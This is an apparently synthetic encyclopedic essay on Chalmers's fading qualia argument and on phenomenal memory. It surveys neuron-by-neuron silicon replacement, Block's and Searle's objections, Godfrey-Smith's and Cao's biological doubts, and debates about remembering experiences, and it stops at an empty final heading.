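# Phenomenal memory and fading qualia: whether experience could fade while reports and memories stay the same

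## The replacement thought experiment and the terms it uses

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about whether conscious experience depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts affect one another. David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in the mid-1990s, and philosophers still disagree about it.

The central case is a spectator at a basketball game. Fans are shouting all round her, the players wear bright red and yellow, and she has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a silicon chip that responds to any incoming signals by sending out what the neuron would have sent, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. They replace the other neurons one by one until none are left. Throughout, she cheers at the same moments, complains about her head, and says that the shirts are bright red. The next day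 she tells a friend about the game, word for word as she would have with her old brain. The question is whether she still saw red at the end and, if not, when she stopped and why she never mentioned it.

The examples of the crowd, the shirts and the headache come from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which argues that her experience would not fade. Opponents answer that it might, and that she would never notice. The disagreement depends largely on what stays the same during the surgery, so this section defines the terms first.

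### Experience, function and a machine with two parts

A state is an experience, or is phenomenally conscious, if there is something it is like for a subject to be in it. There is something it is like to have a headache, but presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.

Functional organisation takes longer to explain, and a small machine helps. It has two parts, A and B, each of which can be on or off, and an input that can also be on or off. Time moves in ticks. A is on if the input was on at the tick before. B is on if A and the input were both on at the tick before. The output is on if B was on at the tick before. Someone who presses the input for two ticks and then lets go gets this:

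| Tick | Input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 | off | off | off | on |
| 4 | off | off | off | off |

The machine responds to a long press and ignores a short one. An engineer could build it from water tanks, where a full tank means "on", an empty tank means "off", and floats and valves carry out the rules. Another engineer could use electrical relays. If both machines follow the same table for every input, and their components depend on one another in the same way, they have the same functional organisation. Chalmers's definition specifies a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules of dependence, but not what the components are made of. The rules fix how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs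 depend on those states.

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states at the same time. Chalmers adds the second condition because his sleeping twin would otherwise count as his isomorph without having the same experiences.

The toy's parts can also be replaced one at a time. Relay A takes the place of tank A, with a float switch to turn water levels into current and an electric valve to turn current back into water. The hybrid still runs through the table. Once B is replaced too, the converters between A and B are no longer needed. Chalmers's surgery works the same way. The first chip needs tiny transducers that turn electrical signals and chemical ions into digital signals, and effectors that turn the result back. Once a neighbouring neuron has been replaced too, a digital link can join the two chips directly. As the silicon patch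 grows, biochemistry remains only around its edge, and in the last case it plays no essential role anywhere. If glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) turn out to matter, they count as components and the surgeons replace them too. Chalmers calls the finished system Robot, and a system about halfway there Joe.

Part A is a very crude memory, since it holds the input from one tick ago. It does this in both the tank version and the relay version. Similarly, the spectator's brain stores a state, her memory record, that determines what she will later say and judge about the game. This record is part of her functional organisation, so any isomorph of hers has it. An isomorph also shares her functional judgements, which are judgements identified by their causes and effects. These definitions don't settle whether having such a record amounts to remembering what the red looked like.

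A system's organisation depends on the grain of the description, meaning how finely an observer divides the system into parts. Chalmers gives the example of dividing a brain into only two components, the left and right hemispheres. This division is too coarse to predict what the spectator will say next. He therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

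He defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality as that system's.

### Which kind of "could"

The question of whether experience could fade while function stays the same can be about logical or nomological possibility. A situation is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and nomologically possible if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. A stone that falls upwards when released, with nothing else acting on it, is logically possible but not nomologically possible.

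Chalmers does not dispute that a silicon isomorph without experience is logically possible, and he finds it hard to deny that people can at least make sense of the idea. With some further assumptions about possibility, this would refute any theory on which experience just is a functional property, but not the claim that a law of nature links functional organization to experience. He points out that people can also make sense of a world without relativity, and nobody counts this against Einstein. Similarly, many philosophers think it is logically possible for a physical replica of a person to have no experience, yet they still expect every actual replica to be conscious.

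The dispute is about nomological possibility. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) accordingly states the principle as a claim about every world that our laws of nature permit. To refute it, an opponent has to make it credible that an unconscious isomorph could exist under those laws, and describing one without contradiction is not enough. Chalmers accepts that his conclusion, that function is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, leaves open whether experience is physical or something further that accompanies the physical by law. He presents his case as an argument from plausibility and says that proof is generally unavailable in this area.

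### The population of China and the water pipes

Doubts that functional organisation is enough for consciousness predate Chalmers's argument. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978; shortened version titled *The China Brain*), Ned Block imagined the people of China working together as a brain that controls a body. Each person plays the part of one neuron and passes signals to others by two-way radio. China has about 1.4 billion people and a brain has more than 80 billion neurons, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt whether such a system has any mental states, and especially whether there is anything it is like to be it. He called this the Absent Qualia Argument. To explain what qualia are, he borrowed Louis Armstrong's reply to people who asked what jazz is, that if you have to ask, you will never know. "Absent qualia" has become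 the name for the case itself, in which a functional isomorph of a conscious being has no experience at all.

John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with water pipes and wind machines. He thought that enough pipes and valves arranged in the pattern of a brain would still not have a mind.

Most people share this reaction, at least at first. Chalmers replies that it should seem just as odd that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, yet they do. Someone who had never encountered a conscious brain and saw only cells exchanging ions would presumably have predicted otherwise. If intuition fails in the one case where everyone knows the answer, it is a poor guide to the others. This weakens Block's case but doesn't show that the population of China would be conscious. Each side has its own intuition and experiments on the question are hard to come by, so the dispute tends to remain unresolved.

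Block describes a strange system and asks whether it has experience. Chalmers instead uses a replacement series, which begins with an ordinary person, whose experience nobody doubts, and changes one cell at each step. Anyone who thinks the last member of the series feels nothing has to explain how experience was lost along the way, and Chalmers argues by reductio that every such explanation is hard to believe. The series can end at a silicon system or at Block's, since replacing the neurons with tiny people instead of chips would in effect produce a population running a body.

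### From Pylyshyn to Chalmers

Chalmers acknowledges that he did not invent the scenario. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was perhaps the first to give a replacement argument, in a 1980 commentary on Searle. Pylyshyn supposed that chips replace more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. In a passage that Cao (2022) quotes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, he expected that you would "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". His dispute with Searle was about meaning, specifically whether words and symbols need the right brain substance behind them to refer to anything, and not about felt qualities.

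Steven Savitt took up the theme in the same journal in 1982, in a two-page paper, *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply*. Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) used homunculi instead of chips. Each homunculus knows a great deal of neurophysiology and carries a small device that can read and change a neuron's state. Cuda was arguing against physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator built of water pipes would be conscious. He did not claim to show that functionalism is true, and he did not address dualist objections.

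By the end of the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec held that gradual replacement would change nothing in conscious experience, according to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural 2018). In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), by contrast, Searle imagined a patient who feels his field of experience shrink as the silicon goes in. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting something red. Searle also considered a version in which the patient slowly becomes paralysed. Chalmers sets that version aside because a paralysed patient does not have the functional organisation of a healthy one, so organisational invariance does not apply to him.

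By then, writers had used the same operation to make a point about meaning, attack Searle, offer a happy prediction and tell a horror story. The scenario alone settles very little. The patient's normal talk isn't evidence either, because the storyteller stipulates it. In Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?*, for example, a gadget of wires and transistors replaces a whole chunk of the brain and, by stipulation, keeps the same causal relations with the rest. It follows from this stipulation alone that the person will speak and behave just as before. In the 1995 paper, and again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers contributed the definition of an isomorph, the restriction to nomological possibility, and an argument about the systems partway through the replacement.

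### Can a chip do a neuron's work?

There is an obvious worry about all this. Perhaps no chip could do what a neuron does.

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, list what the chip would have to match. The speed of a signal depends on the lengths of the neuron's fibres, and small differences in timing can have large effects further on. The cell membrane holds tens of thousands of ion channels that respond to different chemicals in different ways. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside other cells. Blood flow and glia also matter. Many changes build up inside a cell for some time before they affect its firing. Pober and Schwitzgebel suspect that a part that reproduced all of this would have to be another biological neuron.

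Cao, who has pressed this point the most, adds that the neuron may be the wrong unit to replace. For some purposes the relevant unit is a single dendrite, one of the cell's input branches, or a group of them. She also doubts that computing power can solve the problem, since simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computation. She argues more generally that a function limits what can perform it. She thinks even a green brain may be impossible, because although colour plays no part in what a brain does, plausibly no set of green materials could do what a brain does.

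In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith argues about consciousness on the grounds that silicon parts will not do the same things as the living cells they replace. Each response a living cell makes changes how it responds later, whereas engineers build computers to stay the same unless a program changes them. So as the chips go in, he argues, the spectator's insides work more and more differently, and her behaviour gradually changes too. This differs from Searle's position. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, suggests that one might read Searle as saying that a computer could match the broad abilities of a conscious animal and still be made of the wrong stuff.

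Chalmers anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that organisational invariance is a conditional claim that *if* a system is an isomorph of a conscious one, it has the same experiences. If silicon can't reproduce the function of neurons, there are no silicon isomorphs, so no silicon system could be a counterexample. Mogensen, who rejects the fading qualia argument on other grounds, reads the principle the same way and notes that it is consistent with the only possible isomorphs of a brain being made of neurons, glia and the like. Cao agrees that her argument doesn't refute the principle. Block listed several biological obstacles to the replacement but set them aside, and rejected the fading qualia argument even assuming the surgery was possible.

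The reply saves the principle but makes it less interesting. Much of the appeal of organisational invariance lies in what it would imply about systems unlike us, and a law that applies only to brains made of brain cells would imply nothing about them. Chalmers could answer that gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of different systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the law to hold only for those pairs. That seems right, but it falls well short of showing that the law applies to Robot.

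In the 2023 talk Godfrey-Smith goes further and denies that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. He says that even a process taking a millisecond longer in the new system is a tiny functional difference, and that functional similarity only ever comes in degrees. Over a long replacement these differences add up, and experience may change with them: "First a little, then a lot." If he is right, the conditional reply is less reassuring, because hardly anything would ever meet its condition.

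Chalmers answered Godfrey-Smith at the talk with a passage from his 1996 book. Neurons are noisy, so a brain's response to the same situation varies within a band. A replacement whose response falls within that band has done something the brain might have done anyway, so "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Godfrey-Smith replied that noise and constant self-modification are part of how living systems function, and that their effects compound, so comparing single responses is the wrong test. He is probably right about years of life, but Chalmers's argument seems stronger for one evening at a basketball game. Cao, however, suspects that self-modification also matters on short time scales, for instance when a system adapts.

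There is a further difficulty with escaping the puzzle this way. Even if Godfrey-Smith is right, and the spectator's half-silicon brain differs from her old one in timing and in how it adapts, she wouldn't report a slip of a few milliseconds. She may well still say that the shirts are bright red, and remember them that way the next day. If her experience has faded by then, she is badly wrong about it, even though she isn't strictly an isomorph of her former self. If instead her judgements have drifted along with her experience, and she has begun to call the shirts pale, then the fade is an ordinary one, much like dozing off. The biology alone doesn't tell us which of these would happen.

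## How the fading qualia argument works

Suppose every chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did. By the end of the game, a silicon system is sitting in the spectator's seat, cheering and complaining about a headache. Chalmers argues by reductio ad absurdum that this system has experience. He assumes that it feels nothing and tries to show that this leads to something very hard to believe.

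### The premises

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, puts the argument in two premises. If absent qualia are possible under the actual laws of nature, then so are fading qualia. Fading qualia are not possible under those laws, so absent qualia aren't either. This version is accurate but leaves out abrupt loss, which Chalmers has to exclude before he can say that absent qualia would bring fading qualia with them. With the missing steps put back, the argument runs as follows:

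1. Assume that Robot, the all-silicon isomorph of the spectator, has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from the spectator to Robot. Each has one more chip than the system before it, and all of them are her isomorphs.
3. Her experience is vivid and Robot has none. So either experience goes from vivid to absent in a single step, or it fades through intermediate stages.
4. It is very implausible that a single step could end vivid experience.
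5. If experience fades, then some system partway along, Joe, is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
6. It is very implausible that there could be such a system.
7. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the laws of nature allow abrupt loss and a 10% chance that they allow a system like Joe (the numbers are illustrative, not Chalmers's). Then they can't consistently give more than 15% to the idea that those laws allow an unconscious Robot. Conversely, someone who is 60% confident that a silicon isomorph could feel nothing must assign a total of at least 60% to abrupt loss and Joe. Chalmers accepts that an opponent can do this, and says only that the drawbacks are greater than one might have expected. He compares the case to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics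 has to deal with, though it didn't decide between them. In 1995 he concluded that fading qualia were very unlikely to be possible. A year later, in *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) went further and called them "almost certainly impossible".

The series can also continue past Robot to Block's population of China. Chalmers imagines enlarging the silicon brain until it is many square miles across, slowing it to a manageable speed, and then replacing the chips with people one at a time. The 1995 paper has a stranger version, in which the tiny people who have replaced the neurons start to take on each other's jobs. They keep written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work with marks on paper. This is close to Searle's Chinese room, where a man follows rules for shuffling Chinese symbols that he doesn't understand. At every stage of these series, experience must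 continue, fade or stop, so if the argument works for silicon chips, it also works for marks on paper.

Chalmers also thinks a similar argument might cover systems whose organisation is only close to a person's. One could change the organisation a little at a time while the person stays rational and keeps most of her beliefs about her experience. This would help with Godfrey-Smith's complaint that no replacement is an exact duplicate, but Chalmers mentions the extension without working it out.

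### Could one neuron make all the difference?

If we score the vividness of experience from 100 for the spectator to 0 for Robot, and no single replacement lowers the score by more than one point, then the first system to score below 51 still scores at least 50, because the system before it scored at least 51. So the series must contain a system with roughly half-vivid experience unless the score drops sharply at one step. A single score is far too crude to capture experience, but Chalmers makes the same point about the distinctions within it, such as those between shades of red. If the spectator's successors kept all of these distinctions and then lost them all at one step, that would also be abrupt loss.

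Such a drop would mean that an entire field of experience depended on one neuron. In the 1995 paper, Chalmers points out that surgeons could then make the field of experience disappear and reappear by switching back and forth between this neuron and its chip. They could also replace the neuron bit by bit. If the drop still didn't spread out into a fade, a few molecules would make the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing at all. He says that this would require brute discontinuities in the laws of nature, unlike any found elsewhere. The location of the drop would also be arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason for it to come when half the neurons were left rather than a quarter.

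One might object that small causes often have large effects, as in nonlinear dynamics. Chalmers replies that the dependence in these cases is steep but still continuous. If vividness falls from 90 to 10 over a tiny stretch of the series, some systems within that stretch score 50 and have faded experience. He adds that such sensitivity usually results from many gradual dependencies acting together, and that no combination of continuous dependencies can produce a discontinuous one.

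These points are not equally strong. The appeal to laws depends on what fundamental laws are like, so it should be most persuasive to people who think, as Chalmers does, that a basic law links experience to the physical world. The point about blinking is weaker than it looks. Mogensen notes that some scientists take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with gaps between them. If so, nobody would notice the gaps, because nobody would be conscious during them. The 1996 version of the argument leaves the blinking out. Chalmers claims only that abrupt loss is very improbable from the start, not that he has disproved it, and Mogensen has since defended a version of abrupt loss.

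### Joe at the basketball game

If experience does not disappear abruptly, the series contains Joe, whose experience has faded. He has the same seat and view as the spectator, but he sees tepid pink where she saw bright red shirts, hears a distant rumble where she heard a roar, and feels the mildest twinge instead of her throbbing headache. Chalmers chose these details to make the case specific. Joe's experience might instead have darkened almost to black, or changed in some way that nobody can imagine. But it must fade somehow before it disappears, or the loss would be abrupt.

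Joe shouts about the bright red shirts and grumbles about the noise. If a friend asks him to sort the shirts by shade, he does it as well as the spectator would have, because his visual system still distinguishes the same wavelengths. He says that the shades look different to him, although in his experience many of them look the same. He isn't lying, and he has no private doubts about what he says. Since he shares the spectator's functional judgements, he also judges, in that sense, that his experience is bright, loud and full of fine distinctions. Chalmers calls him "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience" and adds that he has no way of getting back in touch.

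Robot says and judges the same things, and if Robot has no experience, those statements and judgments are also false. Chalmers doesn't base his argument on this, because in Robot's case there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. Mogensen observes that Robot's mistakes follow trivially from denying organisational invariance, so anyone who denies it has already accepted them. Joe's case is harder to accept because he has experiences and is wrong about them.

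In a note to the 1996 book, Chalmers considers whether Joe is less wrong than he seems. Having an experience may help to determine what a thought about it refers to, so Joe's concept of a red experience might now refer to pink ones. "I'm having a red experience" would then be true when Joe says it. Chalmers replies that Joe's judgements about distinctions would still be false. If scarlet and crimson look the same to Joe and he judges that they look different, he is mistaken whatever "red" refers to. The lost distinctions therefore support the argument better than the fading of red to pink does.

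Because Joe shares the spectator's judgements, Chalmers can also answer the objection that the argument proves too much. One could try to build a similar series from the spectator to any system that merely behaves like her, such as Block's giant look-up table, which stores an output for every pattern of inputs. Few people think such a table is conscious. Chalmers replies that a system can behave as she does without judging as she does, just as a perfect actor can, so a faded system in this series needn't be wrong about anything. He also says there is no obvious way to get from a brain to the table in small steps.

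The second of these replies seems weaker. Chalmers allows each chip to use its own look-up table to match the neuron it replaces. Surgeons could presumably merge these tables, one chip at a time, until a single table ran the whole brain. At some point it would become doubtful that the system was judging anything. The point about judgement is still enough to answer the objection.

### What the argument assumes about introspection

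Most of the steps so far are fairly easy to accept. The thought experiment stipulates the series of cases, and few people want to defend the view that replacing one neuron could end all experience. The argument depends mainly on the claim that rational conscious beings can generally judge their own experience correctly when their capacity for judgement is intact. Without this claim, Joe could simply be wrong about his faded experience, and there would be no reason to think his case implausible.

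Chalmers offers it as an observation about the world, "one of the most salient empirical facts about consciousness". He doesn't think it follows from the meaning of "experience" or "judgement", and he grants that the description of Joe contains no contradiction. Cuda had taken a stronger view. He thought that talk of such a mistaken system made no sense, because if it did then it would also make sense to suppose that we ourselves are mistaken in this way. Chalmers replies that this does make sense. He thinks he can rule it out in his own case because he has direct experience of bright red. (Joe would say the same.)

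The argument allows that people can be wrong about their own experience. People misjudge it when they are distracted or irrational, and some blind patients insist that they can see, though Chalmers sets these patients aside because their ability to form beliefs is impaired. Joe, by contrast, pays attention, reasons well and is sensible in conversation. His mistake is also far larger than an ordinary one, since it covers nearly everything he feels and he can't correct it by paying closer attention.

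Everyday examples of fading experience don't make Joe's case any easier to believe. A spectator who is dozing off loses experience gradually, but she doesn't go on judging that she is wide awake and watching a vivid game. (If she starts to dream, she may judge something like that, but then she probably is having vivid experiences.) Experience presumably also gets poorer as one goes back along the evolutionary chain from people to trilobites, early marine animals. A dog has less rich colour experience than a person, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. Chalmers finds that function declines along with experience in all these cases, whereas in Joe only experience declines. He says that if this could happen, consciousness and cognition would be much more loosely connected than we have any reason to think.

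This consideration has some force, but two things limit it. Chalmers first claims that conscious beings are *generally* capable of accurate judgement, but when answering objections he claims that *no* rational, unimpaired system could be as mistaken as Joe. The first claim allows exceptions, and his opponents need only one. More importantly, all the familiar cases of experience and judgement staying together, including when both decline, involve brains made of neurons. Nobody has observed what happens when the material changes and the function stays the same. Someone who thinks that experience requires neurons will expect the connection to fail as the neurons are replaced.

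Chalmers could fairly answer that people extend regularities to new cases all the time, and that a world in which experience and judgement always match is simpler than one in which they stop matching in silicon. So the observations favour his view, but probably not strongly enough to make fading qualia almost certainly impossible. Mogensen thinks the assumptions about introspection need to be stated more clearly and supported better, partly because Block denies that Joe is free of pathology. Mogensen also thinks something is obviously bizarre about Joe, and wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument. Chalmers concedes that an opponent can accept that Joe is possible. He finds that position unattractive but "not obviously wrong", and offers a further argument, in which a switch changes the subject's experience back and forth while she watches.

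### Searle's trapped patient

Experience might fade without the person being mistaken about it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines a patient who is going blind because his brain is deteriorating. His doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and he can see again. But the deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until his whole brain is silicon.

Searle describes several possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might carry on unchanged, though Searle thinks it absurd that silicon could do this. The patient might end up fully conscious but paralysed, listening to his doctors say that he is brain dead. Or his field of experience might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same. In this last case, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, reporting a red object. His experience keeps shrinking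 until none is left, while his doctors think he is fine.

Unlike Joe, this patient knows that his experience is fading, but he can't tell anyone. If isomorphs could be like him, experience could fade without any rational being misjudging it, and the regularity that Chalmers relies on would not support his argument.

But Searle claims only that this possibility is "not to be excluded on any a priori grounds", not that it could happen under the actual laws of nature. He uses it to argue that consciousness and behaviour are independent of each other. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of Chalmers's book, Searle uses the silicon brain in the same way. There the machine says "I fell in love with you at first sight" with no more feeling than a tape recorder. Searle's point is again that one can suppose this without contradiction, and Chalmers agrees.

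It also isn't clear that the trapped patient is an isomorph of his former self. Searle stipulates that the patient's outward behaviour stays the same and that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. He suggests that the regions responsible for consciousness, perhaps the reticular formation in the brainstem, are wasting away. A system could meet these conditions and still work quite differently inside from the original brain. That difference doesn't matter for a point about behaviour, but organisational invariance is about systems with the same internal organisation.

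The same issue came up in *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, where Chalmers and Searle (1997) argued about the review. Searle pointed to patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious. He said these patients have the same functional organisation as unconscious people because they behave the same way. In a further reply on his website, Chalmers rightly answered that only their behaviour is the same, because a great deal goes on inside a paralysed patient's head that doesn't go on in an unconscious person's.

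### Is there room for the new beliefs?

The trapped patient therefore threatens the argument only if he is an exact isomorph. Chalmers replies that in such a system "there is simply no room" for any new beliefs. The patient is supposed to have acquired the belief that he can't see, a desire to cry out, and amazement. His remaining neurons can't be responsible for these, because they are among the neurons that supported his ordinary beliefs, and they are doing what they always did. The chips can't be responsible either, at least according to Searle. The only remaining source would be some magical interaction between neurons and silicon that has no effect on anything the system does.

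For example, the same table describes the two-part machine from earlier before and after the engineer swaps tank A for a relay. The table has no column for an alarm that goes off inside the machine without affecting the output. If such an alarm did go off, the machine would have a new state and would no longer be an isomorph of the original.

This reply assumes that how a system functions fixes its beliefs, as Chalmers acknowledges. He thinks that only a very strong kind of dualist could deny that a difference in belief must show up somewhere in a system's processing, even if it never reaches behaviour. In their exchange in *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, Searle objected that this begs the question, because "noticing" could mean either a conscious state or a functional one. The set-up guarantees that the patient won't notice the change in the functional sense, but Chalmers was supposed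 to show whether he notices it consciously. Chalmers responded that he had argued for this, not just assumed it. He said that Searle could be right only if a bizarre and arbitrary law connected physical states with the contents of beliefs. In the book's version, a certain organisation in neurons would give "Pretty colors!" and the same organisation in silicon would give "Alas!"

Searle has a point about the claim that there is no room. The spectator and Joe are physically different, since half of Joe's brain is silicon. Someone who thinks this difference can change what Joe experiences could say it also changes what he believes. To rule this out, beliefs have to depend on the brain's organisation in particular, not just on its physical state, and a defender of neurons won't simply grant that. Chalmers himself allows an exception to the principle. In notes elsewhere in the 1996 book, he says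 beliefs about the felt quality of a red experience don't follow logically from the physical facts, because the quality itself enters into them.

The charge of arbitrariness is much more powerful. On this view, the patient hears the question, finds that he sees nothing, is amazed, tries to say so, hears the wrong words come out and concludes that he has lost control of his voice. Meanwhile, the processing in his head is the kind that normally goes with hearing a question, seeing something red, saying so and waiting for the next question. A law linking this processing to his thoughts would have to replace nearly every normal thought with a different one, and the new thoughts would have to follow from one another and give a true account of what was happening to him. A law that only turned red into pink would not need to be so elaborate. Chalmers says that a twist in experience is one thing,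 but that going from "Nice basketball game" to being stuck in a bad horror movie is "of a different order of magnitude". Anyone who believes that experience fades would do better to say that the subject doesn't know about it.

People who share some of Searle's assumptions could take a more modest view. Searle holds that we can conceive of unconscious mental states only in terms derived from conscious ones. Someone who agreed might say that Joe's thinking fades along with his seeing. His brain still produces the words "bright red", but there is less and less real judgement behind them, so he is losing the ability to have an opinion more than he is mistaken. This view doesn't require Joe to form new beliefs, so there doesn't need to be room for them.

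It still conflicts with Chalmers's claim that conscious beings with the right concepts and working rational processes can form judgements about their experiences. Joe would experience pink and talk fluently about colour, yet be unable to form any real judgement about what he saw. A defender of the fade could reply that Joe isn't rational, however he sounds, so the claim doesn't apply to him. Chalmers counts Joe as rational because he functions exactly as the spectator did, but someone who thinks reasoning has to be conscious won't accept that as sufficient.

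## What it is to remember an experience

The day after the game, Joe tells a friend that the shirts were bright red and that his head was pounding. If his experience had faded, he saw pink and felt only a twinge. He has the same memory record the spectator would have had, and that record determines what he says about the game. It is less clear whether he remembers what the game was like for him.

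A toothache is an easier example than a basketball game. Suppose Ruth had a bad toothache yesterday. She sat at the kitchen table all afternoon with a cold cloth against her jaw, watching the clock until a dentist could see her, and today the tooth is fine.

### The fact, the afternoon and the ache

Ruth remembers that she had a toothache. This is semantic memory, or memory for facts, and she could have it even if she had forgotten that day and knew about the toothache only from the dentist's bill. She also remembers the afternoon itself, including the table, the cloth and the clock. Psychologists call this episodic memory, or memory for events a person has lived through. She may also remember what the ache was like, how it throbbed and how it jumped when she breathed in cold air. "Phenomenal memory" is a convenient name for this, though not an established one. Someone can have the first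 two kinds of memory without much of the third. Many people can describe the room where they were in pain but can't recall how the pain felt.

A memory of an experience is also different from a memory that is itself experienced. When Ruth pictures the kitchen clock, she is having an experience, but what she remembers is a clock. Tonight, in dreamless sleep, she will experience nothing, but she will still remember the toothache in the sense that she could describe it in the morning. Pruss (2007), in *Knowing what pains are like without ever having had one*, similarly says that a woman who has often seen red things knows what seeing red is like even while she looks at green grass and thinks of nothing red. He adds that remembering a physical pain usually doesn't hurt, so Ruth isn't having a second toothache when she recalls the first. He is less sure about colour, because his memories of red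 things seem reddish to him, though perhaps not in the way that red things look reddish when he sees them.

Ruth's experience could fade when she has the ache or when she recalls it. If surgeons replaced half her neurons last night, after the ache, then it was as bad as any other ache, but she recalls it today with a brain that is half silicon. If they operated last week, before the ache, and experience does fade, then the ache itself was only a twinge, and her recollection of it may be faint too. She says the same things today in both cases.

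Chaturvedi, in *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness* (2025), mentions Bernecker's distinction between true and authentic memories, which helps to describe the second case. A memory is true if it gets the past event right, and authentic if it gets the subject's experience of that event right. Joe's memory of bright red shirts is true, because the shirts were bright red, but it isn't authentic if they looked pink to him. With pain, there is much less besides the experience for a memory to get right. Ruth may correctly remember that her nerve was inflamed, but "it was agony" is mostly a claim about how it felt.

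### The memory argument and the transparency reply

It seems natural to say that Ruth remembers both her aching tooth and her experience of the ache. Dignāga, a sixth-century Buddhist philosopher, used this idea to argue that all awareness is aware of itself, and Kriegel and Giustina have recently revived part of his argument. Ruth can remember only what she was aware of at the time. Since she can remember her experience, she was aware of it while she was having it, and not just of her tooth.

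The general version covers every conscious state, including those that nobody ever recalls. Even if a person dies a moment after an experience, it is conceivable that she might have lived to remember it. Kriegel and Giustina conclude that a state is conscious only if its subject is aware of being in it. They call this claim the Awareness Principle and this kind of awareness inner awareness. Their premise about earlier awareness resembles Shoemaker's (1970) "previous awareness condition". This condition says that a person remembers an event only if that same person observed it, experienced it or knew of it in some other direct way when it happened.

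If the argument worked, it might help Chalmers, who needs rational conscious beings to be broadly right about their own experience. Any help would be partial, because being aware of an experience isn't the same as judging it correctly.

Chaturvedi rejects the claim that we can remember experiences in addition to what they present. Perception often seems transparent, meaning that people who try to attend to an experience find only its object. If Ruth tries to concentrate on her ache, she ends up concentrating on her tooth. If she was never aware of anything but the tooth, she has nothing else to remember.

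Giustina replies that someone who saw a car crash can recall how the bang sounded and how the smoke smelled to them, as well as the bang and the smoke themselves. Suppose also that an illusion made a red car look green to the witness, who years later seems to remember a red car. The witness is surely misremembering, even though the car was red, so a memory has to match the experience as well as the world.

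Chaturvedi thinks this refutes only a strong form of transparency, on which everything we are aware of in experience really is out in the world. On a weaker form, it need only seem to be. The green seemed to be on the car, so a witness who correctly recalls green is recalling how the world appeared, and needn't be recalling an experience as well.

Pain looks like a harder case for Chaturvedi, because an ache seems to be in us and not in the world. He answers that the body is part of what appears to us, and points to several theories of pain that would fit this view. On one, Ruth's pain represents a disturbance in her tooth as bad. On another, it is a command from the body, such as an order to protect the tooth. On a third, the unpleasantness has no feel of its own beyond sensations such as burning and shooting. If any of these is right, she can remember her pain fully by remembering how her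 tooth seemed. He allows that moods such as anxiety may be different, but memories of moods wouldn't show that people have inner awareness of every ordinary perception.

A defender could say that inner awareness exists even though nobody can pick it out from the rest of experience. Chaturvedi replies that it would then add nothing to what an experience is like, and that the Awareness Principle would be trivial. So Kriegel needs a feature that belongs to the experience itself. He proposes "for-me-ness", the fact that each experience is given to the person who has it. People rarely notice this feature, but it is supposed to be present in every experience.

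Chaturvedi objects to this with an argument from Utpaladeva, a tenth-century Śaiva philosopher who attacked Buddhists for denying a lasting self. An awareness presents its object by resembling it while being different from it. But for-me-ness is the same in every experience. When Ruth recalls the ache, her recollection has its own for-me-ness, exactly like the one from yesterday that it is supposed to show her. She can't tell which of the two she has found, so finding for-me-ness is no evidence that she was aware of it yesterday. Saying that a throb-for-me differs from other kinds of for-me-ness doesn't help, because the throb already belongs to how her tooth appeared.

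One might answer that the recalled for-me-ness comes with a feeling of pastness, which sets it apart. Chaturvedi objects that the ache didn't feel past when Ruth had it, so a memory that presents it as past is inaccurate, and the memory argument relies on accurate memories. This objection seems weak, because the ache is in fact past and the memory is accurate in that respect. Similarly, printing the date on a photograph doesn't make it inaccurate. Chaturvedi's argument from transparency is stronger. He claims only that memory gives us no good reason to accept the Awareness Principle, which may still be true.

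The dispute matters less to Joe's case than one might expect. Even if people recall only how things appeared, a fade changes what there is to recall, because shirts that look pink don't appear the way bright red shirts do. But Chaturvedi's paper rules out one quick argument Chalmers could use, that Joe must have been aware of his own experience while he watched the game because he remembers the game.

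### How a remembered pain wears off

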